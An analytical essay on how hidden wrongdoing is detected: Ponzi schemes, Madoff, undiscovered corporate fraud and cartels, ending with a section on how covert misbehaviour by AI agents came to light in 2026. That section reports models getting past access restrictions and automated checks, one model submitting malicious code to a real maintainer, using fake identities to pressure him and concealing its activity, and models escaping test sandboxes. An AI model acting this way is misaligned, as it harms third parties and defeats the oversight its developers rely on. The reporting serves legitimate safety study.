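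| Anniversary | Withdrawals due | New money | Cash left | Balances on statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $250,000 | $1 million | $1.75 million | $2 million |
| 2nd | $500,000 | $1 million | $2.25 million | $3 million |
| 4th | $1 million | $1 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| 6th | $1.5 million | $1 million | $1.75 million | $7 million |
| 8th | $2 million | $1 million | None | $9 million |
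| 9th | $2.25 million | $1 million | $1.25 million short | – |

For the first three years more money comes in than goes out, and the scheme looks healthy. By the eighth anniversary it has no cash, but investors believe they own $9 million. It misses its first payment a year later. If the promoter keeps a fifth of all new money, the first missed payment comes on the seventh anniversary.

Growth in new deposits postpones the collapse. If deposits rise by 10% a year, the first missed payment comes on the tenth anniversary, and if they rise by 20%, it comes on the fifteenth. The scheme can continue indefinitely only if deposits rise by at least 25% a year, the same rate as the promised return. After 50 years at that rate, it would need $70 billion of new money annually.

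The same rule holds for other promises. Let r be the promised return, w the share of their balances that investors withdraw each year, and g the yearly growth in new deposits. In the long run, withdrawals divided by new deposits approach

w(1 + r) / (w(1 + r) + g − r)

This is 1 or less only if g is at least r. If the denominator is zero or negative, withdrawals outgrow deposits without limit. The withdrawal rate affects only the timing, and not by much. If investors in the example took out a tenth of their balances instead of a fifth, the first missed payment would come on the eleventh anniversary instead of the ninth.

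A sudden rush to withdraw matters far more. Just before the fourth anniversary, the scheme has $2.5 million in cash and owes $5 million. If no new investors arrive and existing ones ask for more than half their money, it collapses five years early.

None of these dates depends on the size of the scheme. If every deposit were a thousand times larger, the first missed payment would still come on the ninth anniversary, although a huge scheme might run out of new investors sooner. A researcher who counted insolvencies as detections could therefore conclude that size has little effect on detection, whether or not that was true.

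### What the court records show

*Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) examines 376 schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The schemes lasted 4.3 years on average, with a median of 3.1. The median scheme raised $14.7 million from 150 investors, but a few very large ones pulled the average amount raised up to $208 million. Promoters' highest promised returns had a median of 25% a year, as in the example above.

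Deason and colleagues treat the SEC's first court filing as the end of a scheme, because the SEC usually uses that filing to ask a judge to freeze the assets. Some filings stop a scheme that is still paying investors and others follow a collapse, but the data don't show which are which.

Schemes that raised more money tended to last longer, partly because a longer scheme has more time to raise money. The correlation between the logarithms of size and duration was 0.33. A rough estimate from this correlation and the published quartiles is that schemes that raised money twice as fast had lifespans less than 10% shorter. Errors in the start dates would exaggerate even that small difference, as errors in duration do in ACFE's survey.

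Other features of the schemes were better predictors of how long they lasted.

| Feature | Duration, other things equal |
|---|---|
| Promoter advertised in mass media | 40% shorter |
| Promoter had a previous conviction for financial crime | 27% shorter |
| Each type of social tie with victims, such as religion or family | 20% longer |
| Promoter targeted elderly people | 35% longer |

Having several promoters made no clear difference, and neither did the number of perpetrators in ACFE's survey. Promoters who paid others to recruit investors raised about 60% more money, but their schemes didn't last noticeably longer. All the features together explained only about 13% of the variation in duration and less than 2% of the variation in size.

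The result on advertising is the best sign in these data that touchpoints matter. Advertisements reach regulators and journalists as well as investors, and Deason and colleagues had predicted that they would make a scheme easier to detect. But strangers who respond to an advertisement may also withdraw their money sooner than friends would, hastening insolvency. The effect of social ties is ambiguous for the same reason. Fellow churchgoers may be slow to suspect a promoter, slow to ask for their money back, or both. Deason and colleagues also didn't account for promised returns when they analysed duration, so the schemes that advertised may have ended sooner because they promised higher returns.

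In a comparison of US states, those with an SEC office had roughly four times as many prosecuted schemes as similar states without one. The SEC may have put its offices where fraud was common, but it may also find more fraud close to its offices, in which case the data partly reflect where regulators are.

### The surge after 2008

The number of schemes that come to light each year varies with the economy. In Deason and colleagues' data, only four quarters had ten or more endings, all in 2008 or 2009. More schemes also tended to end in quarters when the stock market did badly.

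In a larger count, the surge lasted much longer. Ponzitracker's *Ten Years After Madoff, Updated Ponzi Database Shows Schemes Are Thriving* lists 811 American schemes that came to light between 2008 and 2018, generally those that raised at least $1 million. Their median size was $8 million and the average $71.8 million. The yearly number rose from 40 in 2008 to 118 in 2009. It averaged 100 from 2009 to 2012 and about 62 from 2013 to 2018.

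Ponzitracker attributes the peak to frightened investors withdrawing their money while few new deposits came in, and to regulators becoming more aggressive after failing to catch Madoff. The timing suggests that both mattered. Running out of cash explains the 2009 collapses well, but it is a weaker explanation for 2011 and 2012, when 99 and 103 schemes came to light, because the stock market had been recovering since March 2009. Some of those schemes may have collapsed earlier and taken years to reach court, but more scrutiny probably accounts for part of the total.

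Later counts also reflect how active the authorities were. Ponzitracker's *2019 Ponzi Schemes* lists 60 schemes for that year. Maglich (2024), in *Ponzi Schemes Hit 7-Year High In 2023*, counted 34 in 2021, 58 in 2022 and 66 in 2023, and linked the low 2021 figure to delays during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2023 schemes had a median size of $10 million and an average of $28 million. Phelps (2025), in *June 2025 Ponzi Scheme Roundup*, found at least eight new schemes in one month.

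### Schemes that hid very little

Some online schemes come close to isolating the effect of insolvency. In *The Postmodern Ponzi Scheme*, Moore, Han and Clayton studied "high-yield investment programs", websites that promise enormous returns and pay them out of new deposits. The researchers believe many investors know the sites are fraudulent and hope to get out before the collapse. Other websites openly track which programs are still paying.

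Moore and colleagues visited nine of these tracking sites almost every day from November 2010 to August 2011 and found 1,576 programs, 187 of which were still running at the end. Leaving those 187 out would have made programs look shorter-lived than they were, so the researchers used a standard method from survival analysis that counts each one as having lasted at least until then.

The median program lasted 28 days. Programs tended to last longer if they promised less interest, as expected from the arithmetic, or if they locked up investors' money for longer. About half of the programs promised more than 10% a day, and these were consistently short-lived.

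A quarter of all programs lasted more than three months, and a tenth lasted more than ten months. If the risk of collapse had stayed constant as programs aged, with a median lifetime of 28 days, only about one in ten would have reached three months, and fewer than one in 1,500 would have reached ten. The risk therefore fell steeply with age, probably because the most extravagant programs failed first. Since this risk is mostly of insolvency, a decline in it among Ponzi schemes needn't mean that the surviving promoters are good at avoiding detection.

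Investors in these programs could have helped expose them, but they also had a reason to mislead others, because anyone who had already put money in needed newcomers to follow. Moore and colleagues compared ratings on four tracking sites a week before each program collapsed. Investors' ratings averaged 60%, while the sites' own ratings averaged 22%.

MMM, a scheme that began in Russia in the 1990s, was just as open on a far larger scale. Its organisers presented it as a mutual aid fund whose members sent money directly to one another, and promised returns of 30% a month, enough to turn $100 into about $2,300 in a year. In *Investigating MMM Ponzi scheme on Bitcoin*, Boshmaf, Elvitigala and colleagues (2019) could trace its payments because members had posted their Bitcoin addresses on a public forum beside links to their MMM profiles. The researchers found 15,736 such addresses and about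 423,000 related transactions.

Most of MMM's activity took place between September 2015 and June 2016. At the peak, more than $150 million circulated each day. Reports that MMM had stopped paying its members appeared in April 2016. Activity recovered in May to about a third of its earlier peak, then died away. Over five months, the share of members who had never made a profit rose from zero to 41%.

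MMM's collapse didn't require anyone to uncover a secret, so it isn't evidence about detection. The earlier shutdown in July 1994, when Russian police closed MMM for issuing unregistered securities, isn't evidence either, because MMM had been operating in public. It reopened in 2011.

### Bernard Madoff

Madoff hid his fraud, but the SEC had many chances to discover it. According to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*, the agency received six substantive complaints from June 1992 onwards and conducted three examinations and two investigations. Corruption doesn't seem to explain why the SEC missed the fraud, since the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) found no evidence that improper connections with Madoff or his family influenced the staff involved.

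The office also hired consultants to go through the examinations of 2004 and 2005. Their findings appear in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). (OCIE was the SEC's examinations office.)

A hedge fund manager's complaint prompted the 2004 examination. Madoff claimed to trade large numbers of options, but the manager pointed out that the volume reported by the Chicago exchange was too low to include those trades. Two magazine articles from 2001 had raised similar doubts, and one noted that Madoff seemed able to trade huge amounts of stock without noticeably moving the market. In December 2003 the examiners drafted a letter asking an industry regulator for his trading records, but they never sent it. Their managers later moved them to another project, and they never finished the examination.

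The 2005 examination began after SEC staff found emails at another investment firm expressing worries about Madoff. The examiners mainly looked into whether he was trading ahead of his customers' orders. Madoff first told them he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". The examiners never contacted those clients, and they believed they might face legal liability if they did. They closed the case without finding out how he produced his returns.

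The consultants then did the check that the examiners had skipped. For 14 stocks on 26 January 2005, Madoff's statements to a single client fund showed holdings of 35,682,300 shares. Records at the central depository, which tracks share holdings, showed that his whole firm held 90,200, or about one four-hundredth as many. For every stock and day the consultants checked, the trading shown on another group of funds' statements was between two and twelve times the total that Madoff's firm had reported. They concluded that following up either discrepancy would probably have exposed the fraud.

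The size of Madoff's fraud attracted suspicion. The complaints were largely that he claimed to trade more options than the market could supply. A small fund could have claimed to trade options without anyone noticing a conflict with the exchange's figures. The fraud's size also made the depository records more damning. His firm held some shares for its legitimate trading business, so a small client's supposed holdings would have stood out less.

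The evidence that the fraud's size made Madoff more credible is weaker. One examiner guessed, without any analysis, that Madoff timed his trades so well because he was "extremely well connected" to information about European orders. That was easier to believe of a man who ran a large, genuine trading firm and had chaired the Nasdaq stock market. The 2004 team may also have avoided calling his clients for fear of disrupting his business. But these advantages came mainly from his legitimate firm and his reputation, which had probably helped the fraud grow and would also have protected a smaller one.

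So size gave outsiders better reasons to suspect Madoff, but most of them couldn't prove anything. His clients and their auditors had no access to the trading records that the consultants used. The SEC had access, but its examinations office had no formal procedure for handling tips at the time. All six complaints went to the SEC, so their chances of exposing him weren't independent.

Madoff's scheme ended only when investors withdrew their money in 2008. It had lasted at least 16 years after the first complaint, both because the SEC investigated him poorly and because he could keep paying investors until then.

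### Separating detection from collapse

A fraud can continue after a regulator has recognised it. Ponzitracker's *Ponzi Schemer Who Duped Travis Kelce Caught Hiring Political Consultant* describes a scheme run by Siddharth Jawahar, who received an 11-year prison sentence in September 2026. The scheme began in about July 2016. About six years later, in June 2022, the Texas securities regulator revoked his firm's authority to give investment advice and ordered him to stop engaging in fraud. According to prosecutors, he didn't tell his investors about the order, and one of them gave him another $1 million within weeks. The scheme continued until December 2023, a year and a half after the order.

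To estimate the odds of detection from Ponzi data, researchers would need to know whether each scheme was still paying investors when an outsider discovered it. If a scheme ran out of money before anyone discovered it, they could treat it as having lasted at least that long without discovery, similar to how Moore and colleagues treated programs still running at the end of their study.

The estimated hazard of discovery depends heavily on what share of schemes outsiders discovered before the money ran out. If every scheme in Deason and colleagues' data had ended in discovery, an average life of 4.3 years would imply a constant hazard of about 23% a year. If outsiders had discovered only one in four before the money ran out, the hazard of discovery would be about 6% a year. The true proportion is unknown, and the data also omit schemes that nobody ever discovered.

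Some patterns in the Ponzi data mainly reflect schemes' need to grow. Schemes with lower promised returns and longer lock-up periods last longer because cash drains from them more slowly, and cases jumped in 2009 largely because investors wanted their money back. Other patterns are better evidence about detection. The number of cases stayed high in 2011 and 2012, and cases were concentrated near SEC offices, which both suggest that detection depends on scrutiny rather than size. The shorter lives of advertised schemes may also reflect detection, though less clearly.

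Madoff's case is the best evidence here that large scale can make a fraud easier to detect, since his claims grew too large to be consistent with the market's records. But it also shows that scale can't be relied on to expose a fraud, because for 16 years nobody with access to those records compared them with his claims. The SEC failed to stop the scheme, which ended when it ran out of money. Rita Crundwell, the comptroller who stole from Dixon for 21 years, had promised nobody a return, so her theft was not bound to end in the same way. Covert activity that can continue without growing will not be exposed by running out of money.

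## How much fraud is never discovered?

Embezzlers and cartels that never run out of money may never be discovered, and nearly all the evidence so far comes from cases that were. This selection effect makes fraud look rarer than it is. It can also hide a real link between size and detection, or create a false one.

### How missing cases can hide the effect of size

Suppose 400 thieves steal from different employers. Half take $5,000 a month and half take $20,000. Within each group, half are careless and half are careful. Both kinds are more likely to be caught if they take more.

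| Thieves | Taken per month | Chance of discovery per month | Number discovered | Average duration if discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 careless | $5,000 | 6% | 100 | 17 months |
| 100 careful | $5,000 | 0% | 0 | – |
| 100 careless | $20,000 | 12% | 100 | 8 months |
| 100 careful | $20,000 | 4% | 100 | 25 months |

Employers eventually discover all the large thefts but only half of the small ones, and they catch careless thieves in half the time when the thieves take more. But a researcher who sees only the 300 discovered thefts will find that small and large thefts both lasted 17 months on average. The careful thieves who took $5,000 would have raised the average for small thefts, but they aren't in the data because they were never caught.

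A slight change to the numbers reverses the pattern. If the careful thieves who took $20,000 had a 3% chance of discovery each month instead of 4%, the large thefts would last 21 months on average. The researcher would conclude that larger thefts are harder to detect, although taking more still raises every thief's risk. The risk for careful small thieves doesn't need to be exactly zero, either. At 0.1% a month, most would retire or change jobs before anyone noticed.

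### Which discovered cases enter the data

Many discovered frauds are missing from the data too, because ACFE collected only each examiner's largest case. If an examiner handled five cases, one of typical size had a one-in-sixteen chance of being the largest, because all four others had to be smaller. With twenty cases, the chance was about one in 500,000. The largest of twenty cases is typically bigger than 97% of all the cases examiners see.

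This filter can make frauds that take more each month appear to end sooner. In a hypothetical set of four frauds, there is one for each combination of a monthly take of $5,000 or $20,000 and a duration of 6 or 24 months, so the monthly take has no effect on duration. The smallest fraud took $30,000 in total, and the others took at least $120,000 each. If examiners leave out the smallest, the one left at $5,000 a month lasted 24 months, while the two at $20,000 a month lasted 15 months on average.

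Undiscovered small frauds can therefore hide an effect of size, and the focus on each examiner's largest case can make one appear where none exists. Nobody knows which distortion is stronger in ACFE's survey, so the lack of a clear link between monthly take and duration isn't good evidence that size makes no difference.

ACFE also left out cases where investigators had not identified a culprit or had not finished their work. This may exclude some very large frauds, because complicated investigations were more likely to be still open when the survey closed.

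Court records also miss many of the frauds that employers discover. Employers referred only 54% of the frauds in ACFE's survey to law enforcement, down from 69% in the 2008 edition, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction. Only about four in ten of these discovered frauds ended in a conviction. Among employers who didn't refer a case, 51% said internal discipline was enough, which probably applies mostly to smaller thefts. But 35% feared bad publicity, which may keep some large frauds out of court.

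### What happened when Arthur Andersen collapsed

One way to estimate how much fraud stays hidden is to study companies where nearly all of it came out. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the former clients of Arthur Andersen. Andersen was one of the five biggest accounting firms in the United States and audited about a fifth of large listed companies, including Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's reputation collapsed and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists, investors and short sellers all had strong reasons to look for old problems.

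The researchers compared 353 of Andersen's former clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because the frauds had already begun, fear of the extra scrutiny could not have prevented them.

The share of companies with a discovered fraud is the share that commit fraud multiplied by the chance of discovery. If fraud was equally common among Andersen's former clients and other companies, any difference in discovered fraud must come from the chance of discovery. Suppose 9% of the companies in each group were committing fraud, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients. If 3% of the other companies had a fraud exposed, ordinary scrutiny exposed a third of the fraud there.

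The ratio between the two groups gives an upper limit on the share of fraud that ordinary scrutiny finds, because even the extra scrutiny may have missed some. If 12% of companies were really committing fraud, for example, the 3% caught under ordinary scrutiny would be only a quarter of them.

Dyck and colleagues calculated this ratio for four kinds of misconduct, then repeated the calculation for smaller companies where they had the data.

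| Type of misconduct | Cases at large companies | Share discovered, large companies | Share discovered, smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% | – |
| Accounts later corrected, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% | 42% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% | 29% |
| Accounting misconduct pursued by the SEC | 59 | 52% | 64% |

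Their best estimate is that ordinary scrutiny exposes 33% of corporate fraud, with a 95% confidence interval of 24–45%. It combines two of their four measures, fraud exposed by auditors and corrected accounts, because new auditors were most likely to find those problems. Shareholder lawsuits can also arise from problems such as secret price-fixing, which new auditors would have been less likely to find. Combining all four measures gives 38%.

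The best estimate therefore rests mainly on corrected accounts, which make up 168 of its 189 cases. Dyck and colleagues excluded simple clerical errors, but a company can misapply an accounting rule without intending to deceive anyone. Even the lawsuits involve only alleged fraud, because companies nearly always settle before a court decides whether they meant to mislead investors.

### How reliable is the one-third estimate?

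The most important assumption is that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. If they had been one and a half times as likely to commit fraud, the same figures would mean that ordinary scrutiny exposes about half of all fraud instead of a third, and the estimate would no longer be an upper limit.

Dyck and colleagues tested this by comparing the two groups in 1998–2000, before the scandal. Andersen's clients did no worse on any of eight measures. Four counted misconduct that later came to light, so they can't show whether hidden fraud was equally common. The other four used scores that estimate from a company's accounts how likely manipulation was. These are more helpful, although researchers developed them by studying known cases. The main results also changed little when Dyck and colleagues left out particular industries or regions.

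They then compared the two groups in 2004–2006, when the extra attention had faded, and found similar rates of discovered fraud. If Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, they would probably still have had more discovered fraud. The similar rates also suggest that the main comparison didn't miss many frauds at other companies that ordinary scrutiny exposed later, for example in 2005. If there had been many such frauds, those companies should have had more discoveries than Andersen's former clients in 2004–2006.

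Other likely errors suggest that the true share of discovered fraud is lower than 33%. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to the new firm with them and may have been reluctant to reveal old mistakes. The Enron scandal probably also increased scrutiny of the comparison group, the companies that Andersen had never audited.

Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4% of large companies each year were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, suggests that about 10% were committing it, with a range of 7–14%. The same calculation for corrected accounts gives 41%. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), in a draft also called *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, had estimated that a quarter of frauds come to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud.

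Other methods give different answers, partly because they define misconduct differently. Earlier studies had put the share of companies involved in fraud at 10–18%, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. In *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2020) used past enforcement actions to build models that predict misconduct. One model implied that 22.3% of listed companies were misrepresenting their finances. Dyck and colleagues cite a model by Zakolyukina (2018) in which 6% of accounting manipulation is detected.

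Accounting fraud at listed companies isn't a reliable guide to employee theft, but the figures show how much undiscovered cases could change the estimate. If two thefts went undiscovered for every one discovered, the chance of discovery in the first year would be about 19%, compared with the 56% calculated from ACFE's survey.

The results don't show a consistent effect of company size. Dyck and colleagues conclude from the lawsuits that more fraud goes undetected at smaller companies, but the other two measures suggest that slightly less does. Lawsuits alleging fraud affected only 0.5% of the smaller companies that Andersen had not audited, compared with 2% of the large ones. This may be because lawyers have less reason to sue a small company, which can't pay as much, rather than because people notice fraud there less often. These figures also don't measure how the size of a fraud affects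 its detection, since a large company can commit a small fraud.

### What the length of cartels reveals

Economists have estimated the annual chance of catching a cartel using only how long discovered cartels lasted. Bryant and Eckard (1991) did this first, in *Price Fixing*. They used 184 American convictions from 1961 to 1988 and concluded that federal authorities had at most a 13–17% chance of catching a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year.

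The method assumes that cartels form at a steady rate and that each faces the same constant risk of ending, so a researcher can estimate the yearly risk from the average duration. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) applies the method to 70 cartels that lasted 9.4 years on average. Dividing 1 by 9.4 gives about 11% a year, close to the paper's estimate of 10.7%. The paper reports that a similar study by Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008) found about 13% for cartels that the European Commission had caught.

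A constant risk fits the Spanish data only roughly. It implies a median duration of about 6.5 years, but the actual median was 7.8. Start dates are also uncertain, because investigators may not find a cartel's earliest records. If a cartel began earlier than the evidence suggests, it lasted longer and the estimated risk is too high.

Cartels can collapse because their members cheat on one another, without anyone discovering them. Harrington and Wei showed in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that one can infer from how long discovered cartels lasted how often cartels end, but not how often authorities catch them.

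If a cartel collapses in a given year with probability c, and the authorities discover it with probability d, it survives the year with probability (1 − c)(1 − d). If the authorities discover 83 two-year-old cartels for every 100 one-year-old ones, about 83% of cartels survive from one year to the next. But many combinations of c and d give 83%.

| Discovery per year | Collapse per year | Ended within five years | Discovered within five years | Ever discovered |
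|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | 61% | 54% | 88% |
| 9% | 9% | 61% | 32% | 53% |
| 2% | 15% | 61% | 7% | 12% |

If 17% of cartels end each year, 39% (0.83⁵) survive for five years and 61% have ended. The table assumes that a newly collapsed cartel is as likely to be discovered as an active one. Discovered cartels would last equally long on average in all three rows, even though the authorities eventually catch nearly nine in ten cartels in the first row and only about one in eight in the last. The annual estimates are therefore upper limits, which the authorities would reach only if cartels never collapsed by themselves.

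People have often misread these estimates. Harrington and Wei quote a legal article claiming that "only about 13–17% of cartels in the US are detected". This confuses the annual chance of detection with the chance over a cartel's lifetime. They also criticise economists who treat 15% as the annual chance that the authorities catch and convict a cartel, and admit that one of the two of them had made the same mistake.

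### Do discovered cartels resemble the rest?

Bryant and Eckard suggested that caught cartels typically lasted no longer than those that escaped. Other economists thought caught cartels lasted longer, because very short ones might disappear before the authorities noticed them. Harrington and Wei showed that neither has to be true. If every cartel faces the same risks, the authorities discover the same fraction of the cartels that reach each age, so the discovered ones are a fair sample.

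Differences between cartels can make the average duration of discovered cartels lower or higher than the average for all cartels. If some cartels are easier to discover, they are overrepresented in the data, and they tend to be short-lived because discovery ends them, so the average is too low. If some are more likely to collapse, many of those vanish before anyone discovers them. The discovered cartels are then unusually stable, and the average is too high.

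To see how large these biases might be, Harrington and Wei studied 224 American cartels that began between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average. They considered many mixtures of collapse and discovery risks, giving more weight to those that fitted the durations well. They estimated that a cartel had a 17.4% chance of ending each year, with a likely range of 14.4–20.4%. The average duration of discovered cartels could be from about 15% too low to 10% too high.

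That is reassuring about the average duration, but it doesn't rule out a substantial group of cartels that hardly ever collapse or get discovered. Harrington and Wei excluded mixtures with such a group because the average duration would then be infinite. They also assumed that the average chance of discovery was between 2.5% and 20% a year. The modest bias they found therefore depends partly on leaving that group out.

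Legal cartels give a rough idea of how often cartels collapse without any threat of prosecution. Finland allowed cartels for decades, and Harrington and Wei cite an estimate that only 4% of its legal manufacturing cartels ended each year. If illegal American cartels collapsed equally rarely, a 17% annual chance of ending would imply an annual chance of discovery of about 14%. But illegal cartels probably collapse more often, because their members can't meet openly or take a cheating partner to court, so the chance of discovery is probably lower than 14%.

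### Catching the same firms twice

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to count animals they can't see. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch another sample. Suppose they mark 100 fish in a lake and later catch 50, of which 10 have marks. They have recaught 10% of the marked fish. If marked and unmarked fish are equally easy to catch, the 50 are also about 10% of all the fish, so the lake contains about 500.

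Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied this capture-recapture method to firms, since some members of a punished cartel go on to join another. If a firm was caught in 1990 and again in 1996, then in this model it could have been caught in the years between but wasn't. Ormosi used many such histories to estimate the chance of discovery for each year separately.

The data covered 492 firms, 94 of them repeat offenders, in 110 European Commission cases. The estimated chance of discovery was below 20% in all but three years from 1985 to 2005, and often below 10%. It peaked around 1993, when the United States revised its leniency programme, and around 1998, soon after the European Commission introduced its own.

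Ormosi treats these figures as upper limits for all cartels, because firms that the authorities have never caught are probably harder to catch. However, a repeat offender may have behaved honestly for several years between cartels, and counting those years as missed chances to catch it could make the estimated chance of discovery too low. García-Verdugo and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2018), who made a similar objection and used another method to estimate that American cartels had a 9–23% annual chance of punishment between 1970 and 2009.

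Only 29% of the firms in Ormosi's data remained catchable a year after their first capture, but about 88% of those then remained catchable in each following year. Firms that were no longer catchable may have closed, stopped fixing prices or become better at hiding it, and the method can't distinguish between the last two.

### Measuring the effect of size

Even a large effect of size on detection could fail to show up in how long cartels last. Suppose the authorities discover 8% of large cartels and 2% of small ones each year, but small cartels are less stable, so 15.5% of them collapse each year compared with 10% of large ones. Both kinds then have about a 17% chance of ending each year, so the discovered ones last equally long on average despite the fourfold difference in the annual chance of discovery.

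Knowing whether each cartel was still active when the authorities discovered it would help, but that information can also be misleading. Harrington and Wei point out that members may shut down a cartel when they learn that a customer has complained. By the time a formal investigation begins, the cartel appears to have collapsed by itself, even though the complaint led members to end it.

Dyck and colleagues' method is more promising, because it can measure hidden fraud of different sizes. Suppose the extra scrutiny had exposed large frauds at 4% of Andersen's former clients and small frauds at 6%, while ordinary scrutiny exposed large frauds at 3% of other companies and small ones at 1%. Ordinary scrutiny would then be finding three-quarters of the large frauds but only a sixth of the small ones. Dyck and colleagues grouped their results by company size rather than fraud size. With only 21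 to 168 cases for each type of misconduct, dividing them further would have left very few in each group.

Researchers could also use capture-recapture to compare firms of different sizes, but 94 repeat offenders are too few for precise estimates. A large firm with many divisions may also take part in several cartels at once, so the authorities would catch it more often than a small firm even if each of its cartels was as well hidden as the small firm's.

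## How has covert misbehaviour by AI systems come to light?

As with fraud, the record of misbehaviour by AI agents includes only the cases that somebody discovered. The record is also very short, with nearly all the detailed cases dating from 2026. Most of them come from tests of hacking skill, in which the testers switch off some safeguards and ask a model to break into a practice target. But investigators can usually read a transcript of what the model did and run the same situation again.

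### An OpenAI model built for long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal trial of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's own rules, which were to post them on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then published its method.

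OpenAI quickly closed the contribution, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Nobody was hurt, and the contest arguably gained from it, but OpenAI couldn't take the information back despite the prompt discovery.

In another case, the model searched for other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When an automated check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check and wrote that it was doing so, both in its reasoning and to the user.

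OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from these failures, trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that can halt a session. The monitor reads the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier tasks. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

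OpenAI credits the discovery to a small, monitored trial, but it doesn't say who noticed first or how long that took. Its pre-release tests had missed the problem. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview emerged only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review. Discovery can also be much slower. The AI Incident Database quotes a Washington Post report that OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks what a group of its models had done in a cybersecurity test that spring.

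### A security alert in London

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published a much fuller timeline of one case in its *Incident Report*. The report covers a July 2026 test in which agents had to find a piece of data hidden in a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, after deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse.

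In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats this count.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only inside a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

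The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI detected it up to three days later, on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself. The maintainer's refusal had blocked the attack but had not alerted AISI.

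That one alert led to the discovery of all the rest, as in the correlated detection described earlier. AISI reviewed all 122 runs and catalogued the 19 actions. It then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

One case can't show whether the scale of the activity helped to expose it. The agent that set off the alert carried out most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. If every action were equally likely to set off an alert, the busiest agent would be the most likely to set one off. But the kind of traffic, rather than the amount, seems to have triggered this alert, so a single transfer might have been enough.

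AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was able to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October, with real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

### Had the model made an honest mistake?

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the model had simply been mistaken. The researchers restarted it from just before it submitted the code, this time simulating every action, and added to its notes up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

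With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in all 25 reruns. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it mostly answered that the attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 reruns.

Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, such as the presence of a file that many human programmers keep for their AI assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because all the clearly invalid reasons they found supported carrying on with the task. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises Anthropic's own verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty.

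In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did so in at most 1% of runs. However, these newer models also suspected far more often that somebody was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model usually stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated.

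### Incidents in old transcripts

Anthropic found its own cases by searching its past records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company began looking in July, after OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Until then, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it had run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

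The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. The incident had gone unnoticed since January.

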